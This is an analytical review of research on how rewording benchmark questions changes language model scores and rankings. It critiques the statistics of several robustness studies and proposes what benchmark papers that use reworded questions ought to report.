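Riccardo Lunardi and three colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini reword each question from six multiple-choice tests five times, without changing the answer options. They then gave the original questions and all the rewordings to 34 models, none newer than 2024. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions, five did about equally well and one did better.

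These counts don't show how much the scores fell. For each model, the researchers drew 1,000 random versions of the test, using one of the six wordings, including the original, for each question. They counted a model as worse off if its original score was above the middle half of the 1,000 results. If a model gets a fifth of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others, on a test of about 14,000 questions, that middle half extends only about 0.1 points to either side of the median. A loss of a quarter of a point would then be enough to count.

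The paper gives no average loss, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording. The original scores average 59% if each of the six tests counts equally, which implies a loss of about 5 points. If each question counts equally, they average 55%, because most of the questions come from the three hardest tests, and the implied loss is about 1 point. Lunardi and colleagues don't specify which average the 54% is, and it may not cover exactly the same questions as the original scores.

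Four of the 34 models have identical scores on all six tests, all between 22% and 27%, so they presumably chose the same option number every time. Rewording a question can't change such a model's answer, and the model will be right about a quarter of the time. These four probably make up most of the five models whose scores held steady on MMLU, in which case rewording lowered the scores of nearly all the models that were really answering the questions. They may also explain why, to the puzzlement of Lunardi and colleagues, the models with up to 15 billion parameters that changed their answers least also tended to be the least accurate in that size range.

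The researchers did not check by hand whether the rewordings kept the questions' meaning, and they list this as future work. They took some reassurance from two observations, neither of which is good evidence. Models gave more different answers as the number of wordings grew, but adding wordings can't reduce the number of different answers, whether or not the wordings are faithful. The average score was also the same on the first and fifth rewordings, which shows only that the fifth was no worse than the first.

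### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 15,858 MMLU questions, synonym substitution lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and changes of sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. On SQuAD, F1 fell by 3.38 points with synonym substitution and 2.72 with changes of structure. On AMEGA, a set of open-ended questions about medical cases, models lost 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50, respectively.

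Kostić and colleagues attribute the larger losses from synonyms to models' reliance on familiar words, but the SQuAD result suggests that damaged answer options such as "Ladder of necessities" may explain much of the difference on MMLU. SQuAD has no answer options, and the researchers left the correct answers in its passages unchanged. Synonyms lowered F1 on SQuAD by only 0.7 points more than new sentence structure did, or about 1.5 points more if only exact answers count. On MMLU, the difference was 6.1 points.

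Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and Kostić and colleagues conclude that size does not make a model more robust. But a weak model, whose score is already close to the 25% expected from guessing, has few points to lose. It seems fairer to compare each loss with the model's margin over guessing, which is its original score minus 25:

| Model | Original MMLU score | Points lost with synonyms | Share of margin lost |
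|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, the larger models were somewhat more robust. All 11 models that originally scored above 75% lost between 15% and 18% of their margin, though they come from five developers. Their losses could be this similar because the rewriter damaged about one question in six so badly that models could only guess, or because strong models all have the same trouble with unfamiliar words. Someone who knows the subjects could tell which explanation is right by checking a few hundred of the reworded questions, which are public.

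### Smaller losses in Brittlebench

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, in three ways. The table gives each model's average score on the original questions and the change in points for each kind of rewording.

| Model | Original | New words | New sentence structure | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | −0.08 | −0.38 | +0.07 |
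| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | −4.83 | −5.66 | −4.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | −0.56 | −1.18 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | +1.92 | +2.37 | +2.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | +2.73 | +1.78 | +3.23 |

Six of the eight models lost less than a point even with the worst of the three rewordings, and two of those six gained with all three. GPT-5, by contrast, lost 5.66 points with its worst rewording. The 95% interval for that loss is wide, from 0.69 to 12.35 points, because the loss varied greatly among the six tests.

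Much of GPT-5's loss may have little to do with new words. It also lost 3.68 points when Romanou and colleagues added spaces around the punctuation, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.19. Rewording lowered GPT-5's score by only one or two points more than this edit, which left every word in place. GPT-5's original score doesn't seem to have been luck, since its score stayed within a point of the original when the researchers added spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's score apparently changed after almost any edit inside the question. The researchers ran each version only once and did not test GPT-5 with more reasoning, so it is hard to conclude more.

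The effect of rephrasing also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Without examples, some kinds of rewording raised Llama 3.1 70B's score, but with a few examples in the prompt, the same kinds lowered it by 3.3 to 4.3 points. Qwen3 8B's largest loss rose from 0.60 points without examples to 3.15 with them.

### Why the same model can lose 8 points or gain 3

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Substituting synonyms lowered its MMLU score by 8.1 points in Kostić and colleagues' test, while GPT-4o's rewording raised its average score across six tests by 2.7 points in Brittlebench. The averaging could explain some of the difference, but the studies also differ in what they reworded, who did the rewording and how carefully it was checked.

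| Study | Reworded text | Rewriter | Human check of meaning | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | Questions | GPT-4o mini | None | About −1 or −5 on average |
| Kostić and colleagues, synonyms | MMLU questions and options | Llama 3.3 70B | None reported | −7.7 on average |
| Kostić and colleagues, sentence structure | Mainly MMLU questions | Llama 3.3 70B | None reported | −1.6 on average |
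| Romanou and colleagues | Questions | GPT-4o | Ratings by three annotators | −5.7 to +3.2 |
| Navarro Carranza | Questions | Two 7B models | Informal | −10 to −6 |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | Questions | GPT-4.1 mini | About 1,250 pairs | −7.3 to +3.2 |

The most consistent losses from rewording only the questions come from the study with the weakest rewriters. Navarro Carranza used 599 science questions from the two parts of ARC. On the easier part, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral-7B from 84% to 74%. On the harder part, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89% to 83% and Mistral-7B from 75% to 69%. Manual inspection found that some rewordings added or left out information. The samples are also small, so if 13% of the answers flipped, each of these losses could easily be 4 points larger or smaller.

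*Same Question, Different Answers*, by Kazem Faghih and colleagues, shows how much a few faulty rewordings could affect scores even after careful filtering. They gave 13 models reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical tests, averaging about eight rewordings per question on GSM8K. The models had to write their own answers, so rewording could not damage any answer options. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, changes in average scores ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.4. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points.

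Eight of those models had originally scored above 90% on GSM8K, and they lost between 4.3 and 6.3 points. But when Faghih and colleagues took each model's most common result over all wordings of a problem, the same eight lost only 0.1 to 2.2 points. So most of the failures occurred on a minority of each problem's wordings, which may have been either hard for the models or faulty. Five annotators compared a sample of the GSM8K rewordings with the originals and disagreed with the automatic checks in 7.6% of cases. If most of these were faulty rewordings that the checks had missed, they could account for the whole loss.

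A stricter filter supports this suspicion for the strong models. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only rewordings that both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 accepted, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. They then measured the share of problems on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its most common result. That share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Bad rewordings evidently caused a good part of the strong models' few inconsistencies, but only a small part of Llama 3 8B's.

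Faghih and colleagues report that up to 23% of questions changed their label after rewording, but their largest figures need careful reading because a label on the factual tests could be "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Qwen3 1.7B's label changed on 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions, although it answered only 1.1% of them correctly in the original wording. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which would not affect a benchmark score.

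Machine rewriting can also make questions easier, so an average change near zero could result from two opposite effects of several points each. *RoParQ* keeps only questions on which rewording had already produced inconsistent answers, so its results are not comparable with averages over whole benchmarks.

### Rankings mostly survive

Rewording affects the ranking of models much less than their scores. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, Kendall's tau between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9 on all six tests. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so a change of a few points could hardly have reordered most of them. Kostić and colleagues, who describe leaderboards as brittle, found almost no change in ranking on MMLU but more on their other two tests, where rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.93.

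In the paper's most striking example, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD after synonym substitution, but the score differences were small. The fall appears in the published scores when models are ranked by the measure that gives credit for answers similar in meaning to the correct one. On that measure, GPT-4.1 Nano led the four models that overtook it by at most 0.4 points before the rewording and trailed them by at most 0.5 points afterwards. The test used only 1,000 questions, so a new sample in the original wording could also have changed the order of these five models.

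Romanou and colleagues report average rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 for six open models after rewording. Adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.91. Rewording therefore changed the order only slightly more than an edit readers would hardly notice.

### The worst of twenty wordings

Thakur and colleagues report far larger effects because they measure the gap between a model's best-case and worst-case scores across rewordings. Their tool, BenchDrift, produced an average of about 20 accepted rewordings per problem, and eight open models answered 500 problems from each of MMLU, GSM8K and a set of harder mathematics problems. The worst-case score counts a problem as correct only if the model got the original and every rewording right, while the best-case score counts it if the model got at least one version right. The gap averaged 74.7 points over the 24 combinations of model and test.

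Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. The worst case counts a problem as wrong if Phi-4 fails any wording of it, and the best case counts it as right if Phi-4 solves any wording. Rewording GSM8K without picking the wordings that Phi-4 fails wouldn't necessarily lower its score to 38.2%.

Even a small effect per rewording produces a huge gap when each answer has to survive 20 of them. Suppose every rewording has an independent 5% chance of breaking a correct answer. The chance that an answer survives all 20 is

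0.95²⁰ = 0.36

so 64% of correct answers fail at least once. Suppose each rewording also has a 5% chance of fixing a wrong answer. Then 64% of wrong answers become right at least once. Three models with exactly this sensitivity but different original scores would get the following results, in percent:

| Original | Average on one rewording | Lost at least once | Gained at least once | Worst case | Best case |
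|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 86 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 32.3 | 96.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 17.9 | 82.1 |
| 30 | 32 | 19.2 | 44.9 | 10.8 | 74.9 |

The strongest of these models would lose only four points on a typical reworded test, but its worst case is almost 58 points below its original score.

The table also shows why strong models have more to lose. Thakur and colleagues found that strong models lost many more answers than they gained, while several weak models gained more than they lost. They conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording. But the three invented models show the same pattern although they are equally sensitive, simply because a model with 90% has nine times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. If a share h of both right and wrong answers flips at least once, and a is the original score as a fraction, then

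losses − gains = h × a − h × (1 − a) = h × (2a − 1)

This is a straight line that rises with the original score. Thakur and colleagues found an almost perfectly straight line, with a correlation of 0.98, but arithmetic alone would produce most of the pattern.

The comparison reverses when losses are measured as a share of each model's correct answers, with the strong models less sensitive to wording than the weak ones. On GSM8K, 59% of Phi-4's correct answers and 60% of GPT-OSS-20B's became wrong under at least one rewording. The shares were 94% for Mistral-7B and 97% for Granite-34B-Code, the two models that were weakest on average.

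Real rewordings are not independent, so the 5% example shows how the counting works and doesn't estimate BenchDrift's true rates. Thakur and colleagues also tested how their result depends on the number of rewordings, using about 13 per problem. A single rewording flipped roughly 20% of the problems in one direction or the other, and the full set flipped 67%. If the flips had been independent, the full set would have flipped about 95%, so they evidently concentrate on certain fragile problems. The 20% figure is still high, and it is the one to compare with studies that use a single rewording.

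### BenchDrift's controls

Thakur and colleagues tested several other explanations for their results, including that the models doing the rewriting, checking and grading had created the effect. When they used other models in these roles, the share of problems lost at least once fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, but the ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed. Most of the effect therefore remained, though about a quarter of the losses depended on the original choice of models for these roles.

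The tested models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording did the most harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. They lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into smaller questions, and 27.9% when it was retold as a story. The agreement is good evidence that the flips were not just noise. It is weaker evidence that the fault lies with the models, because they all answered the same rewordings, and a faulty rewording would harm all of them.

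The researchers also found that rewording turned 38.1% of the models' low-confidence correct answers into wrong ones, as well as 18.5% of the correct answers to which the models had assigned the highest probability. Losses were lowest, at 19.6%, when a problem's length stayed about the same, and rose when it got either shorter or longer.

Thakur and colleagues never ran the same wording twice, so their results lack a useful control. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most random variation but not all of it. The closest substitute for the control is their mildest change, which only added whitespace and still made 11.7% of correct answers wrong. New wording therefore can't account for all of the 27.9% of correct answers lost when they rewrote problems as stories.

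Qwen3-8B's score on the original GSM8K questions also looks odd, at 48.0% in BenchDrift compared with 93.2% in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Something other than mathematical skill must have affected many of its results in one of the two studies. Perhaps the model ran out of space before finishing, or the grader misread its replies. Either fault could affect one wording of a question but not another, and the difference in score would then count as an effect of rewording.

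Thakur and colleagues report only the original, best-case and worst-case scores for BenchDrift. They have the data to calculate an average over all the rewordings, and that average would be directly comparable with the other studies' results.

### No test of lower overlap, and few results for new models

None of these studies was designed to reduce the number of words that a question shares with a source text. Most of the tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, have no source text. Kostić and colleagues used SQuAD but reworded its passages as well as its questions. Lunardi and colleagues used RACE, whose questions are about a passage, but their published prompt includes only the question and the options. The models may have had to answer without the passage, which would help explain why the best of them scored only 74%. Faghih and colleagues did limit word overlap, but only between each reworded question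 and the original question. These losses therefore measure the effect of new wording in general, and shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of removing a word-matching shortcut.

The newest models in the main comparisons are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Results for later models come from specialised tests. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026), small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families translated 716 requests from operators, and three rewordings of each, into formal service targets. Rewording lowered scores on valid requests in 14 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 9.4 points. When the prompt included examples, the loss was at most 2.5 points for the Qwen models and the larger Gemma model. Rewording had a larger effect on the models' ability to reject invalid requests, with the rejection rate falling by 8.7 to 18.8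 points without examples or step-by-step reasoning. An ordinary question-answering benchmark would not measure this effect, because every question in it has an answer.

Two studies from October 2026 found no reliable average change after rewording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but between 8% and 23% of their answers changed. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions about whom or what to save first. The researchers dropped a rewording if either of two judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, found a fault in it. On the remaining 262, the choices of four models did not shift reliably. These questions have no correct answers, so the result concerns preferences, not accuracy, but the selection method is a good example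 for other studies because it did not depend on the tested models' answers.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions with typing errors rather than new wording. The errors lowered its accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest loss among the leading systems tested. This gives little idea of how GPT-5.4 would do on rephrased questions, because a typing error can make a word unreadable, while a good rewording leaves the question intact.

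## Why the effect of rephrasing often goes unmeasured

Nobody seems to have counted how many benchmark authors reword their questions without running models on the originals. Individual papers show that some do, but authors rarely explain why they left an experiment out, so readers have to infer the reasons.

### What Bean and colleagues counted

The closest thing to a survey is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each paper, one of 29 experts answered a list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it was scored and what its authors claimed.

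Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, 35.2% compared results with those on similar benchmarks, and 32.4% included a human baseline. These figures are approximate because pairs of experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

None of the experts' questions covered whether the authors had reworded anything or run models on two wordings, so the review doesn't show what share of benchmarks omit the comparison. The closest figure is 7.7%, which one passage describes as the share of benchmarks that took all their tasks from another benchmark and a later passage describes as the share that were improved versions of older ones. Bean and colleagues did not count how many of these papers reported scores on both versions. In their checklist for new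 benchmarks, though, they say that anyone who adapts an existing dataset should "report and compare performance on the new benchmark against the original".

Later papers can overstate the evidence. Romanou and colleagues cite this review for the claim that benchmark creators often fail to check whether arbitrary format effects or prompt-related biases compromise their results. The review didn't count such checks, though the claim may well be true given the low rate of statistical testing.

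### A benchmark without its original questions

RETINA, a benchmark for searching an encyclopedia with a picture and a question, is a clear example of the omission. In *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove a shortcut found in older benchmarks. There, the picture shows the subject of the right article, so a system can find the article by comparing pictures. A RETINA picture shows something else that the article mentions, such as a reservoir when the question asks which cycling path crosses its dam.

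A language model wrote the questions and then reworded them to reduce their overlap with the articles. BM25 ranked the right article in its top five results for about 37% of the questions before the rewording and 25% after. Lee and colleagues then removed the questions for which BM25 still ranked the right article in the top five.

The original questions therefore existed, and BM25 ran on both versions. But the main results give the scores of the five systems under test only on the final questions. The paper's limitations section doesn't mention the missing comparison, and its list of data for release doesn't include the originals.

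A system called MuKA found the right article for 64.9% of the questions in an older benchmark, but for only 20.8% in the easier half of RETINA. Lee and colleagues conclude that drops like this confirm that the systems rely on shortcut cues. However, the RETINA questions had also been reworded, run through the BM25 filter and screened by people, who kept only 29% of the questions they reviewed. These steps could also have lowered the scores.

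The paper has better evidence for the image shortcut. When the researchers added pictures of related subjects to each article, recall on the same half of RETINA rose to 43.2%. The questions were the same, so their wording can't explain the gain. But the improved system still scored 22.6 points lower than on the older benchmark, and rewording may account for some of that gap.

### A benchmark that kept four versions

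Wasserman, Pony and colleagues (2025), in *REAL-MM-RAG*, show how much the original questions can add. Their benchmark tests searches of 8,000 pages of IBM reports, manuals and slides. A language model reworded every query at three levels, from slight changes to a thorough restructuring, and the researchers scored eight systems on all four versions. These are the results for four of them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

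| System | Original | Slight | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 52.7 | 41.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| BGE-M3, an embedding model | 43.3 | 39.2 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| ColQwen, which searches page images | 78.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| ColQwen, trained on reworded queries | 81.6 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 71.0 |

BM25 leads the embedding model BGE-M3 by 9.4 points on the original queries but trails it by 8.1 points on the most heavily reworded ones. Someone who saw only the second result would conclude that BGE-M3 searches these documents better, when which model is better depends on how closely users' wording follows the text.

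Scores on the original queries also affect how to interpret the training result. Training ColQwen on reworded examples raised its score on the most heavily reworded queries by 5.7 points. It also raised its score on the original queries by 2.7 points, so only about 3 points of the improvement are specific to new wording.

Only a language model checked that the rewordings kept their meaning, and the comparison had no control rephrasing, so part of each drop in score may come from rewordings that changed a query's meaning.

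Other researchers have run smaller comparisons. Venugopal and colleagues used 1,500 of FormBench's 5,459 test queries, and Kumar and colleagues ran two of their 22 models on reworded versions of MMAU-Pro. Wang and colleagues tested about 150 reworded questions about company documents, but did not print the original scores beside the new ones. All three teams used the original wording for their main results and tested rewording as a side experiment. The comparison matters more for a benchmark like RETINA, whose only published scores come from reworded questions.

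### Likely reasons for leaving it out

One likely reason is that authors edit questions in place. If an annotator improves a question in a spreadsheet, the new text replaces the old, and the original may be gone by the time anyone thinks to compare the two. SelQA avoided this because it added its paraphrases as extra questions and kept the originals.

Authors may also see rewording as quality control, like correcting a typo, rather than as a change whose effect needs measuring. The annotator instructions for *LongBench Pro* (2026), a bilingual benchmark on long documents, encourage refining model-written questions "to improve quality". In MMAU-Pro, experts and language models checked the grammar and style of every question before the benchmark was final. The questions that Kumar and colleagues call original in their rephrasing experiment may therefore already contain language-model edits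 whose effect nobody measured.

Edits that look like tidying can have large effects. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested whether a language model could improve search queries by rewriting them. One query about the coronavirus used the early name "2019-nCOV", while most of the documents used "COVID-19". With the newer name in the query, the search score rose from 0.32 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. An editor who standardises terminology could make the same change without considering that matching the documents' wording makes them easier to find. Of the 50 queries in that set, 30 did better after rewriting and 16 did worse.

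The extra work is a weaker reason than it seems for leaving the effect unmeasured. A second set of questions doubles the number of answers to generate and grade, which adds a lot of time if each answer takes an agent an hour, but little for ordinary multiple-choice tests. Romanou and colleagues report that a typical run of an open model took 5 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Their whole study took far more computing time because it involved more than 1,800 runs. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* calls manual rewording infeasible at its scale, but it needed 264,761 rewordings. Researchers who have already reworded a benchmark, and checked the rewordings as they should, only need to run and grade the original questions.

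Researchers with a small benchmark may expect the comparison to be inconclusive. With 200 questions, 13% of which flip between right and wrong, the 95% interval extends about 5 points to either side of the estimate, so a three-point loss could easily go undetected. But an interval from −8 to +2 still rules out a loss of 15 points, which the rephrased score alone can't do. RETINA has about 2,000 test questions, so its size was not an obstacle.

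Finally, benchmark authors may take a lower score as a sign that rephrasing worked. If the best models all score about 95% on a benchmark, they are hard to tell apart, so authors have a good reason to want difficult questions. Wasserman and colleagues list "enhanced difficulty" among the four essential properties of a benchmark like theirs, and the quality checklist in *LongBench Pro* requires that at least one model fails each question. But vague wording also makes questions difficult. An author who expects rewording to remove a shortcut, and then sees low scores, has little incentive to test whether the rewording also made the questions vague.

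These reasons fit the published papers, but none gives them as its reason for omitting the comparison. Interviews with benchmark authors, or a review of which papers mention rewording, would be better evidence.

### When the original score doesn't matter

A team can reasonably choose not to compare scores on the original and rephrased questions. Some original questions are faulty. For example, "How were the initial reviews?" doesn't identify the television series, so a model's score on it provides little information. And a team that only wants to know which of two models does better on the final questions doesn't need the originals.

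Publishing the originals would also defeat part of the purpose of keeping a rephrased set private. Yang and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that a model trained on one wording of a question can do much better on another. Bean and colleagues likewise warn that a model may have memorised information closely related to a benchmark question, and they recommend keeping some questions private.

Neither argument is enough to support a claim that rewording removed a shortcut, because that claim is about how scores changed and needs a score on the original wording. The same applies to comparisons with an earlier version of the benchmark. Suppose last year's best model scored 82% on the old wording and this year's best scored 78% on the new one. The newer model may be worse, or the questions may have become harder. Running either model on both versions would help to tell which.

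An author who corrects faulty questions while rewording others can leave the corrected ones out of the main comparison and report them separately. Suppose the author edits 1,000 questions, correcting faults in 100 and only rewording the other 900. A model gets 780 right both before and after the edits, so the editing seems to have had no effect. But if the model went from 40 to 70 right on the corrected questions and from 740 to 710 on the reworded ones, the new wording lowered its accuracy on the reworded questions by 3.3 percentage points.

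Researchers can keep the original questions secret and still publish the results by running the originals privately and reporting only the numbers of losses, gains and unchanged answers. This sends a second wording of each question to any company whose model they test, so they may prefer to use a sample.

### What a rephrased set can show by itself

A reader with only the rephrased scores still knows how well each model did on those questions in that wording. Large differences between language models would probably remain with the original wording, since most studies found that rewording changed rankings much less than scores. We can't safely assume this for different kinds of search system, as the reversal between BM25 and BGE-M3 shows.

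A high score on rephrased questions is more informative than a low one. If a model answers 95% of the rephrased questions correctly, rewording can't have lowered its score by more than 5 points, because the original score can't be above 100%. If the questions also share almost no words with their sources, the model evidently doesn't need shared words to answer most of them, unless it has memorised the answers. A score of 20.8%, like MuKA's, could reflect a drop of up to 79 points, no change or a gain, so it can't show that a system relied on shared words.

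Comparing questions with more and less overlap inside the rephrased set may suggest a problem, but it doesn't measure the effect of rewording because, as with SQuAD, the two groups contain different questions.

### Recovering or rebuilding the originals

The first place to look for the original questions is the project's own files. Shared documents often keep a version history, and annotation tools may log each edit. If a language model did the rewriting, each request contained the original question, so saved requests and replies may include both the original and the rephrased version.

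If the drafts are gone, the team can generate new ones from the same material. Lee and colleagues plan to release the facts behind each RETINA question, along with their code and prompts. This should let others write new questions without the paraphrasing step. The new questions would come from the same process as the lost drafts, though they would not be the same questions.

The BM25 filter complicates such a test. BM25 found the article for 37 of every 100 questions in their original wording and for 25 after rewording. The filter removed those 25 and kept the other 75. BM25 must have found the article for at least 12 of those 75, or 16%, in the original wording. A comparison on the kept questions alone would therefore show BM25's score falling by at least 16 points, when it fell by 12 on the full set. A fair test has to include the questions that the filter removed.

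If the original materials are unavailable, a writer can reword the published questions to restore the source's vocabulary, as Bandel and colleagues' workers did for ALSQA. If the writer makes some questions clumsy, models will score lower on the rebuilt set, and the comparison will understate how much the earlier rewording lowered scores. The team should describe the result as an estimate based on rebuilt questions.

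A random sample is enough for either method, and *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) is a good model for reporting a small check. The study compares how well questions about a coding task can be answered from an agent's report and from the full context. The researchers reworded 300 of the reference answers used for grading, then graded the same responses again. The gap between the two scores narrowed by 1.0 point, with an interval from −4.2 to +2.4. They say this doesn't establish equivalence, and that individual grades changed for 18.3% of the answers based on reports. They also warn that the result can't replace their main estimate, because they deliberately oversampled questions on which the two grades disagreed. A benchmark team can avoid this problem by sampling at random.

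### The minimum report

A benchmark paper that uses reworded questions should include at least the following, which would fit on one page:

- **The rewording:** who or what rewrote the questions, with which instructions, and whether the "original" questions had already been edited.
- **Overlap:** the average before and after, with the formula. A low figure for the final set doesn't show that rewording lowered it.
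- **Corrections and exclusions:** how many questions had faults, how many the authors dropped, and whether any model's answers influenced the choice.
- **Meaning:** how many pairs people compared, and how many of these had changed in meaning.
- **Results:** for each model, the numbers of questions it got right in both wordings, only in the original, only in the new wording and in neither, with an interval for the difference.
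- **Access:** which version is public, and where other researchers can request the rest.

Authors who ran only the reworded questions can still report everything except the comparison with the originals. They need one sentence about that gap in the limitations section: "We did not test any model on the original questions, so we do not know how rewording changed the scores."
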